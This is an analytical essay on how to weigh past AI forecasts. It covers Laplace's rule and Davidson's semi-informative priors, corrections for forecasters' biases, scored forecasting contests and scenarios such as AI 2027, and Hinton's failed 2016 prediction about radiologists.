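The oldest method comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* gives the general formula for the next attempt's chance of success as (S + 1) ÷ (T + 2), where S is the number of successes in T past attempts. If each year counts as one attempt, the chance of success next year after n years without any is 1 ÷ (n + 2).

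*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. After 64 years of failure, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gave a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson did not trust this answer, because Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, before any attempt has failed. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The result also depends on the unit of time. If an attempt lasts two years instead of one, the ten-year chance is 83%, and if it lasts a month, 99%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson's shorter account of the problem, applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003. The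 rule would have given the tower a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year.

Davidson's solution was to choose the first-year chance from other knowledge, such as how long ambitious research projects usually take. If that chance is 1/k, then after n failed years the yearly chance is:

1 ÷ (k + n)

It is as if the forecaster had already seen one success in k imaginary attempts, and each real failure added one more attempt to the total. Laplace's rule is the case where k is 2. Over the seventy years from 1956 to 2026, the formula gives these results:

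| First-year chance | Chance of seeing no AGI in seventy years | Yearly chance afterwards | Fall in yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 81% | 1/370 | 19% |
| 1/10 | 11% | 1/80 | 88% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 1/72 | 97% |

A person who started with a yearly chance of 1/300 thought AGI was probably very hard and expected a long wait, so seventy years without it should not change that person's estimate much. A person who started at 1/10 would have been surprised, and should lower their estimate far more. The failures therefore bring the two estimates closer together, from a factor of thirty apart to less than five.

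Seventy years of failed attempts therefore can't by themselves justify a tiny chance of AGI in the next decade. In Davidson's model, forecasters can put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% only if they would have thought, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. That view may be reasonable, but forecasters who hold it need to argue for it separately.

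The size of the change also depends on how firmly a forecaster holds the starting figure. Davidson's full formula for the yearly chance is 1 ÷ (k + n/v), where 1/k is the starting chance, n is the number of failures, and v is larger the more firmly the forecaster holds the starting figure. With a start of 1/100 and fifty failures, the yearly chance falls to 1/105 if v is 10, to 1/150 if v is 1, and to 1/600 if v is 0.1. Davidson thought the fall to 1/105 too small and the fall to 1/600 much too large, and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

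Choosing k is the hardest part. Davidson used several reference classes, including eleven major goals that scientific and technical fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Because that list contains only successes, Davidson allowed for fields that had failed and took 1/300 as a cautious estimate. Davidson also drew an estimate of about 1/170 from the yearly chance that mathematicians would settle a famous open conjecture. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central figure. With each calendar year counted as a trial, the central figure gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

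### Counting effort in place of years

Calendar years are a crude measure because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in AI researchers' cumulative years of work as one attempt. If that total grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth rate for American research effort as a whole, a year contains about four attempts. At 11% a year, Davidson's estimate for AI, it contains between ten and eleven.

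Davidson set the chance of success per attempt so that a field growing at the ordinary rate would get the same answer as before. For AI, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. Faster growth means more failed attempts in the past, which lower the forecast, and more attempts in the future, which raise it. When the starting chance is low, the past failures matter little and the extra future attempts have the larger effect. When it is high, the two effects nearly offset each other, so a first-year chance of 1/50 gave 16% instead of 12%.

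Another version counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system as one attempt. A thousandfold increase is then about 700 attempts, however long it takes. Davidson's central estimate from this version was 15%, but it depended on guesses about how much would be spent on computing for the most expensive system of 2036, from a cautious $100 million to a bold $100 billion. Davidson averaged the three ways of counting, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% as reasonable.

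A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model, called the model useless because AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability. The commenter is right that AI research didn't begin with a single attempt at AGI, but Davidson argues that the trials need not be real. They are a way of spreading belief over how much time or effort AGI might take, and the results depend mainly on the chosen inputs. Davidson also tested a version in which researchers must finish several steps in order, which makes early success almost impossible. After about fifty years, its yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of the simple model's, provided that both gave the same chance of success in the first century and the number of remaining steps was not assumed.

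A more serious limit is that Davidson deliberately left out everything AI systems can do. The model describes what someone might believe who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort had gone into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. A forecaster in 2026 knows much more, and has to add it afterwards with Bayes' rule. Using calendar years, a start of 1/300 gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years. Suppose the forecaster judges the abilities of current systems to be twenty times more probable if AGI is coming within ten years than if it isn't:

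- Starting from 1/300: 10 : 369 × 20 = 200 : 369, or about 35%
- Starting from 1/10: 10 : 79 × 20 = 200 : 79, or about 72%

The 20 is invented, and people who disagree about AI would choose very different numbers. But the calculation shows that a forecaster can give full weight to seventy years of failed predictions and still reach a substantial probability if the new evidence is strong.

### Moving the date or widening the range

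So far the misses have shown only whether to trust a forecaster. Misses that are all in the same direction may also show how to correct the next forecast. Suppose Omar and Lena each predicted the dates of five AI milestones, and every milestone came later than predicted.

| | Years late | Average | Next forecast | Corrected forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 5, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 6 | 2040 | 2046 | 2044 to 2048 |
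| Lena | 1, 2, 15, 1, 11 | 6 | 2040 | 2046 | 2031 to 2061 |

The ranges assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Omar's errors are so consistent that anyone using his forecasts should simply add six years. Lena's errors have the same average, but adding six years would have improved only two of her five forecasts and made the other three worse, so her next forecast mainly needs a wider range.

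Even the six-year shift is doubtful in Lena's case, because two large errors produced most of it. A forecaster can handle this by making only part of the correction. Suppose that, before seeing any of her record, we thought her long-run bias could go either way and would typically be about four years. With five errors as scattered as hers, the average is uncertain by about 2.9 years. The share of the correction to apply is:

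4² ÷ (4² + 2.9²) ≈ 65%

That moves her forecast by about four years, to 2044. If all five errors came from one mistake, they should count as one error with an uncertainty of about 6.6 years. The share then falls to 27%, and the forecast moves by less than two years.

Shifting a forecast also makes sense only if the cause of the earlier errors still affects it. Perhaps Omar's predicted dates were always too early because he forgot that regulators would need to approve the product. If he has now allowed for approval, a listener who adds six more years corrects the same mistake twice. Nobody should apply a correction to a different forecaster or problem without checking that the cause is the same. Simon's forecast about chess was thirty years too early, but Hut's forecast about Go was already too late, so adding thirty years would have made it less accurate.

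Errors may also grow with the length of the forecast. If milestones predicted for ten, twenty and forty years ahead arrived three, six and twelve years late, it makes sense to multiply the predicted wait by 1.3. This would lengthen a two-year forecast by about seven months. Adding the average error of seven years would lengthen it to nine years, which is far too long.

The same choice arises with probabilities. Say a forecaster often gives events an 80% or 20% chance. If those events happen 60% and 5% of the time, both figures are too high, and a listener should lower them. If they happen 60% and 40% of the time, the forecaster is overconfident in both directions, and the listener should move both figures towards 50%.

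### Giving older cases partial weight

For all of these calculations, forecasters have to decide which past cases to include. They can count a case in part. An old forecast about a chess program might count as a quarter of a case when the new question is about a general-purpose model.

Suppose that two of ten old forecasts came true, and three of four recent ones. Each recent case counts as 1 and each old case as w, so the weighted base rate is:

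(3 + 2w) ÷ (4 + 10w)

The last column of this table adds new, independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8.

| Weight of each old case | Base rate | After the new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 54% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 86% |
| 1 | 36% | 82% |

Before the forecaster accounts for the new evidence, the choice of how much weight to give the old cases changes the answer by 39 percentage points, which is more than most single pieces of evidence would. Afterwards, it changes the answer by 14 points. Even a small weight matters, because old cases outnumber recent ones. Uncertainty about how relevant the old cases are is therefore less of a problem for a forecaster who has strong evidence about the question at hand than for one who has only the record.

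Davidson's report considers a more extreme case, in which the count of failures begins around 5000 BC because people have arguably wanted to automate their work since then. With a first-year chance of 1/100 and full weight for every year, this earlier start lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22%. Because ancient years saw very little technical progress, Davidson also tried giving them less weight. Weighting years by world population gave 4.6%, by economic growth 4.0%, and by growth in French income per person, a stand-in for technological progress, 5.0%. Discounting ancient years raised the estimate about twentyfold, and the three methods differed by at most one percentage point.

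No formula can supply the weights, so a forecaster has to choose them by judgment. It is safest to do this before looking at which forecasts came true, when the weights are harder to adjust to suit a conclusion, and to base them on whether the cause of the earlier failures still applies. If early forecasts failed because people who expect fast progress are the ones who choose to work on AI, those failures remain relevant to forecasts by AI researchers today. If they failed because success at chess turned out to require little general ability, they matter less for a system that people have already tested on many kinds of task. A forecaster who can't decide between these explanations should publish the answer for several weights, as in the table, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

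## How forecasts of AI progress since 2021 have turned out

Forecasters who want to give recent predictions more weight than old ones need recent predictions that someone has scored. Since 2021, several groups have collected dated forecasts about AI and published the results. They chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, so these collections are much fairer samples than quotations from Simon or Hut.

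### The first contests and surveys

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams that range from high-school to postgraduate level.

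| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to pass 50% by 2025, which surprised Steinhardt, but it did so in 2022. On both MATH and MMLU, the result fell outside the range the forecasters considered 90% likely. They had some bad luck, because the 50.3% MATH result came out on the day of the deadline, and Hypermind limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a team with a good track record, for a 2026 MATH forecast with no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than the one reached in 2022.

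Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for the second year in July 2022, just after seeing these results. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best scores by June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, both near the middle. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website that gives more weight to users who have been right before, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% in July 2022, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models should already give 74.2%. Some people had evidently learned from the first year's miss, but two benchmarks are too few to show that they had corrected by the right amount.

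In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted six milestones that had come earlier than the median researcher expected and six that had come later or were overdue. Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and for that survey Alexander counted nine early and none late.

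That count makes the second survey look worse than it was. The researchers surveyed in 2022 gave no milestone a median date before 2024, so none could be late by 2023. The speed of some successes is better evidence against their forecasts. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. A forecaster whose median is five years, and who thinks success is equally likely each month until it happens, should give it about a 3% chance of happening in the next three months. Forecasts like these imply that about one of the 29 milestones still open that summer would be met within three months. But ChatGPT alone met all five, so they amount to one large surprise rather than five separate ones.

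The 2016 researchers' record, which was even when Alexander graded it, has also worsened since. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 researchers expected it in 2037, but OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026.

Metaculus forecasts of AI progress were less one-sided. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each of the 69, Prieto (2023) recorded where the true value fell in the forecast distribution in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. If forecasts lean neither way, these positions should be spread evenly from bottom to top, and for all the questions taken together they were.

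But the forecasters made opposite errors that cancelled out. They expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though that could have been chance. When they expected too much, they were often far off. Outcomes fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th percentiles, whereas with well-calibrated forecasts they would fall in the higher range four times as often.

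Prieto warned against reading too much into the overestimates. One set of questions was about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. Paper counts over six months can depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a much broader test. Some were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Over four months they answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they did this in four stages, and the organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made others' forecasts more accurate.

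By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares what happened on four AI questions with the probabilities each group had given. One of the benchmarks, QuALITY, tests understanding of long passages of text.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
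| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A benchmark score can take many values, so these figures make sense only as the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A group whose median forecast was exactly right would have given 50%. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was therefore a good forecast, and their other figures are less bad than they look.

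The superforecasters' figures are still hard to attribute to luck. If their forecasts had no bias in either direction and the four outcomes were unrelated, all four figures would be 20.1% or lower only about once in 600 times (0.201⁴). But the outcomes were clearly related, since all of them depended on how fast language models learned to reason. If the outcomes had been perfectly correlated, the chance could have been as high as one in five.

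Some participants knew about the earlier miss. Steinhardt quotes one who took the first year's MATH result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". In the opening stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but the new forecasts were still too low.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about some climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 600,000, but they removed about 10,000. Adjusting all of the technology forecasts in the same direction would have made either the AI forecasts or the climate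 forecasts worse.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

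These results support extending a trend rather than relying on a general impression, at least for a few years ahead. They are less useful for choosing which trend to extend. In 2021 few systems had attempted MATH, and all had done badly, so there was hardly a trend to extend. The rule of forecasting no change would also have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, so it must have done well on other subjects.

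In the same tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. The results therefore don't support a claim that accurate forecasters are either more or less worried about long-run risk than others. They are a weak test of whether people who forecast AI well hold particular views about its dangers, because most of the 38 questions were not about AI.

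### People who already expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 people did. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though few had more than five years of it. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, thought the respondents probably expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world.

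The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, on which human experts score 1.0. SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to repair real software, Cybench uses problems from hacking competitions, and OSWorld uses simple tasks on a computer desktop. The last column compares the actual rise in scores with the rise the median respondent expected.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Best score | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
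|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24% before some respondents answered. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when the best known score was 66.3%, but it later corrected that figure to 72.6%, so the respondents were further off than the verdict suggests.

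The reasons people gave for their forecasts help explain the misses on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. Some expected slow progress on Cybench because the problems seemed hard, and didn't look at how fast scores had been rising. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish strong results on a hacking test because high scores might attract scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, people argued that companies were training models specifically to do well on the benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI found these arguments reasonable and was puzzled that the best score stopped near 81%, when 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run.

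Respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are weak evidence of when AI will take over most work.

People who follow AI closely can still be surprised by its progress on particular kinds of task. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reports having expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's set of tasks. It turned out to be about twenty times as long.

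### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, partly to find out which forecasters are most accurate. The ride-hailing and Millennium Prize forecasts come from this survey. Every month, researchers put new questions to AI scientists, people in industry and policy, economists and superforecasters, and they often ask the public the same questions.

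Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

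The five-year forecast came true within weeks, but the test had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 then solved five, a score of 33%, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecasts were almost certainly too low, but this result can't show by how much. They also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

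In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, this time at an 80% success rate. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already close to the experts' forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

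The experts' forecast was reasonable. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, which was the long-run trend the MIT speaker had quoted. But forecasters who looked only at recent models saw a steeper trend. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the doubling time at four to four and a half months.

The question asks for the record, so the answer can't be below 3.1 hours. From there, even the slower trend gives about 6.7 hours by the end of the year, and the faster estimates give 10 to 12. These figures could be too high if Mythos was unusually far ahead of the trend, but the experts would be right only if progress almost stopped after May.

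### Leaders and scenario writers who expected too much

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Six months later, AI was writing far less than 90% of the software industry's code. That October, Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with.

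He had not said whose code he meant. Most listeners would have assumed he meant code in general, and on that reading the forecast failed. If he had meant Anthropic's own code, outsiders could have learned much less from the forecast about how soon AI would change other programmers' work. But demand for AI programming tools was growing fast. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025 and over $2.5 billion by April 2026.

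Anthropic's larger forecast, "powerful AI" by early 2027, will soon reach its deadline. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls it regrettable that the prediction is vague and has no intermediate steps that anyone could check. It describes the prediction as unlikely to come true.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes many intermediate steps in a scenario where an invented company called OpenBrain automates AI research and builds superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project, to which two of the scenario's authors belong, graded the early part in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and returned to the scenario that August.

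| *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Agents that act as personal assistants "struggle to get widespread usage" (mid-2025) | Correct |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company has revenue of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Rivals are "3–9 months behind OpenBrain" | The top US companies were at most about two months apart |
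| In real use, "no longer any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024" | Doubtful, because xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" |
| "China Wakes Up" and brings its AI projects together (mid-2026) | Had not happened by August 2026 |

The clearest failure was on SWE-bench Verified, where the authors expected the best score to rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose 2.5 points. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated progress on this benchmark.

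The AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It averaged the predictions by category because 7 of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Growth in time horizons has two grades because a graph the authors had published contained an error. Growth was almost exactly on pace with their forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph.

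In August the estimate rose to between 70% and 90%. Faster progress explains only part of the rise, because the graders had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions as out of date, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had missed badly.

In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research far more than the team behind *AI 2027* had expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this speedup put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In earlier gradings, AI's effect on research had been among the items furthest behind. But METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, so the grade for the scenario's most important claim could still change a lot.

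A scenario is also harder to score than a probability. The authors chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year for AGI, but each thought AGI would probably come later. On balance, they expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario, so a pace of 65% doesn't by itself show that they were overconfident.

Results at the end of 2026 will test the forecasts more sharply. At the scenario's central pace, models would by then complete tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with 80% success. The expert panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours. Even doubling every four months from Mythos's result would give only about 12 hours, so the scenario's forecast will probably prove much too high and the experts' too low. METR may have trouble confirming this, because time horizons are harder to measure when tasks are longer.

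### Which way to lean on each type of question

Most groups underestimated progress on benchmarks. Anyone who discounted the tournament experts' forecasts in 2022 because of Simon and his contemporaries would have made those forecasts worse. Halving the experts' average probability, for instance, would have lowered it from 24.6% to 12.3%, when a higher figure would have been more accurate. But raising the forecasts of people who already expected fast progress would be a mistake without some further reason. AI Digest's respondents were too low on two benchmarks and too high on one, and *AI 2027* was too high on the same one.

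Commercial forecasts missed by more. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI checked whether the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was already out of date; the right figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents had expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

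The most enthusiastic forecasters came closer, though one may have overestimated progress. *AI 2027* underestimated OpenAI's revenue by $2 billion, and one of the graders said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* projected AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do*, an evaluation from March 2026, rated this the clearest miss because the highest figure at the time was $60 billion. A reader replied that missing by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially with months still to go. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) instead rates the prediction that freely downloadable models would fade as the clearest failure, because the best of them were still only months behind the leaders.

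People can start paying for a chatbot in minutes, which may be why revenue kept up with capability. Driverless taxis need approval city by city, so the panel's ride-hailing forecast for 2027 may well prove too high, even though other commercial forecasts were too low.

Forecasts about society have so far tended to predict too much change too soon. AI Digest's median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The figure was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% a year before. The biggest error that the AI Futures Project found in *AI 2027* was also about public attention. The project's graders suspected that they had chosen a poor measure, because people seemed to be talking about AI much more than a year earlier. A poll that records only each person's most important problem misses people who worry about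 AI but worry more about something else, such as prices.

The results were the opposite for questions about danger. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Respondents did worst on weapons, mainly because they underestimated how much models could help people who are not experts. Many doubted that a model would come up with a truly new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thought they were right, but OpenAI could also give the higher rating to a model that meaningfully helped someone with basic training.

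## Whether failed predictions about older, narrower systems still apply: the radiology case

People who doubt current forecasts about AI and jobs often cite one that Geoffrey Hinton made about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better than people within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, in 2026, the United States is short of radiologists.

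Most of the programs hospitals could buy in those years looked for one abnormality in one type of scan. General-purpose models, and newer medical models that check for over a hundred conditions, may not have the same weaknesses. How much Hinton's error should count against a forecast about these newer systems depends on why his prediction failed.

### What Hinton got right and wrong

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would take over reading images, a subject he knew well. His advice to stop training radiologists also assumed that hospitals would use the AI and would then need fewer radiologists, and he had no special knowledge of either. His claims about accuracy, use and jobs therefore need separate scores.

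Hinton's prediction about accuracy came true early for some individual findings. The researcher Deena Mousa notes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. A 2026 article in Knowable Magazine credits Hinton with foreseeing that AI would match or exceed doctors' performance, which is too generous if it means performance on everything a radiologist reads. No system could match radiologists across all that work by 2021, and in 2026 radiologists still outscored every general-purpose model on a test of hard cases.

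The radiology prediction has a mixed record on use. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology. About half of American radiologists now use AI in some way, according to *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. But nearly all of this software assists a doctor rather than reading scans alone.

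The claim about jobs failed. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade. That growth is weak evidence by itself, because the country limits the supply of radiologists. The online essay *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* points out that a fall in demand might therefore lower their pay without changing their number. But pay also rose, averaging $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa gives a lower figure, $520,000, which was 48% above the 2015 average, or roughly 10% after inflation. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiologist jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than sixty days.

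These figures don't rule out that AI has saved labor. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, much faster than the number of radiologists, and AI may have helped them keep up. But following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have made today's shortage far worse. Training often takes five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped taking new trainees in 2016, the last ones would have qualified in about 2022.

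In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI to become more efficient and accurate. That explanation fits his prediction that AI would read scans better than radiologists, but not his advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if hospitals will need fewer of them.

### Why tools for single findings did not replace a whole job

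Mousa gives several reasons why the tools had so little effect on employment. A typical tool answers a single question, such as whether a chest CT scan (a detailed three-dimensional X-ray) shows lung nodules. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of tools to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the tools but only a minority of American scans.

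The tools' accuracy could also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from an unfamiliar hospital, partly because hospitals use different equipment. Developers had trained the tools on clear images with undisputed diagnoses, which doctors already find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Better accuracy would not have removed the legal and financial obstacles. The FDA sets a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor. IDx-DR, one of the few programs to meet it, checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and must refuse any that are too blurred or poorly lit. Developers who retrain an approved model must get it approved again. Many malpractice insurers cover only diagnoses that a licensed physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could injure many patients at once. Medicare and Medicaid,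 the main public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

Radiologists also do much besides reading scans, which took only 36% of their time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. The rest went on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the reading, and the other work grew in proportion to the number of scans, the hospitals would need as many radiologists as before if the number of scans rose by 56% (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). Imaging grew by about that much when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. American imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

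A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read scans. For someone who spends 90% of the day reading, the number of scans would have to rise tenfold. The 36% figure is good evidence about hospital staff in 2012, but a forecaster shouldn't apply it to the whole profession today.

### Mammograms, where a newer narrow system did better

Software for reading mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, has a much longer history. The FDA approved an early kind, called computer-aided detection, in 1998 after trials in which it helped radiologists find more cancers. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

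Doctors' reliance on the software may have been part of the problem. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film was clear if the computer had marked nothing on it.

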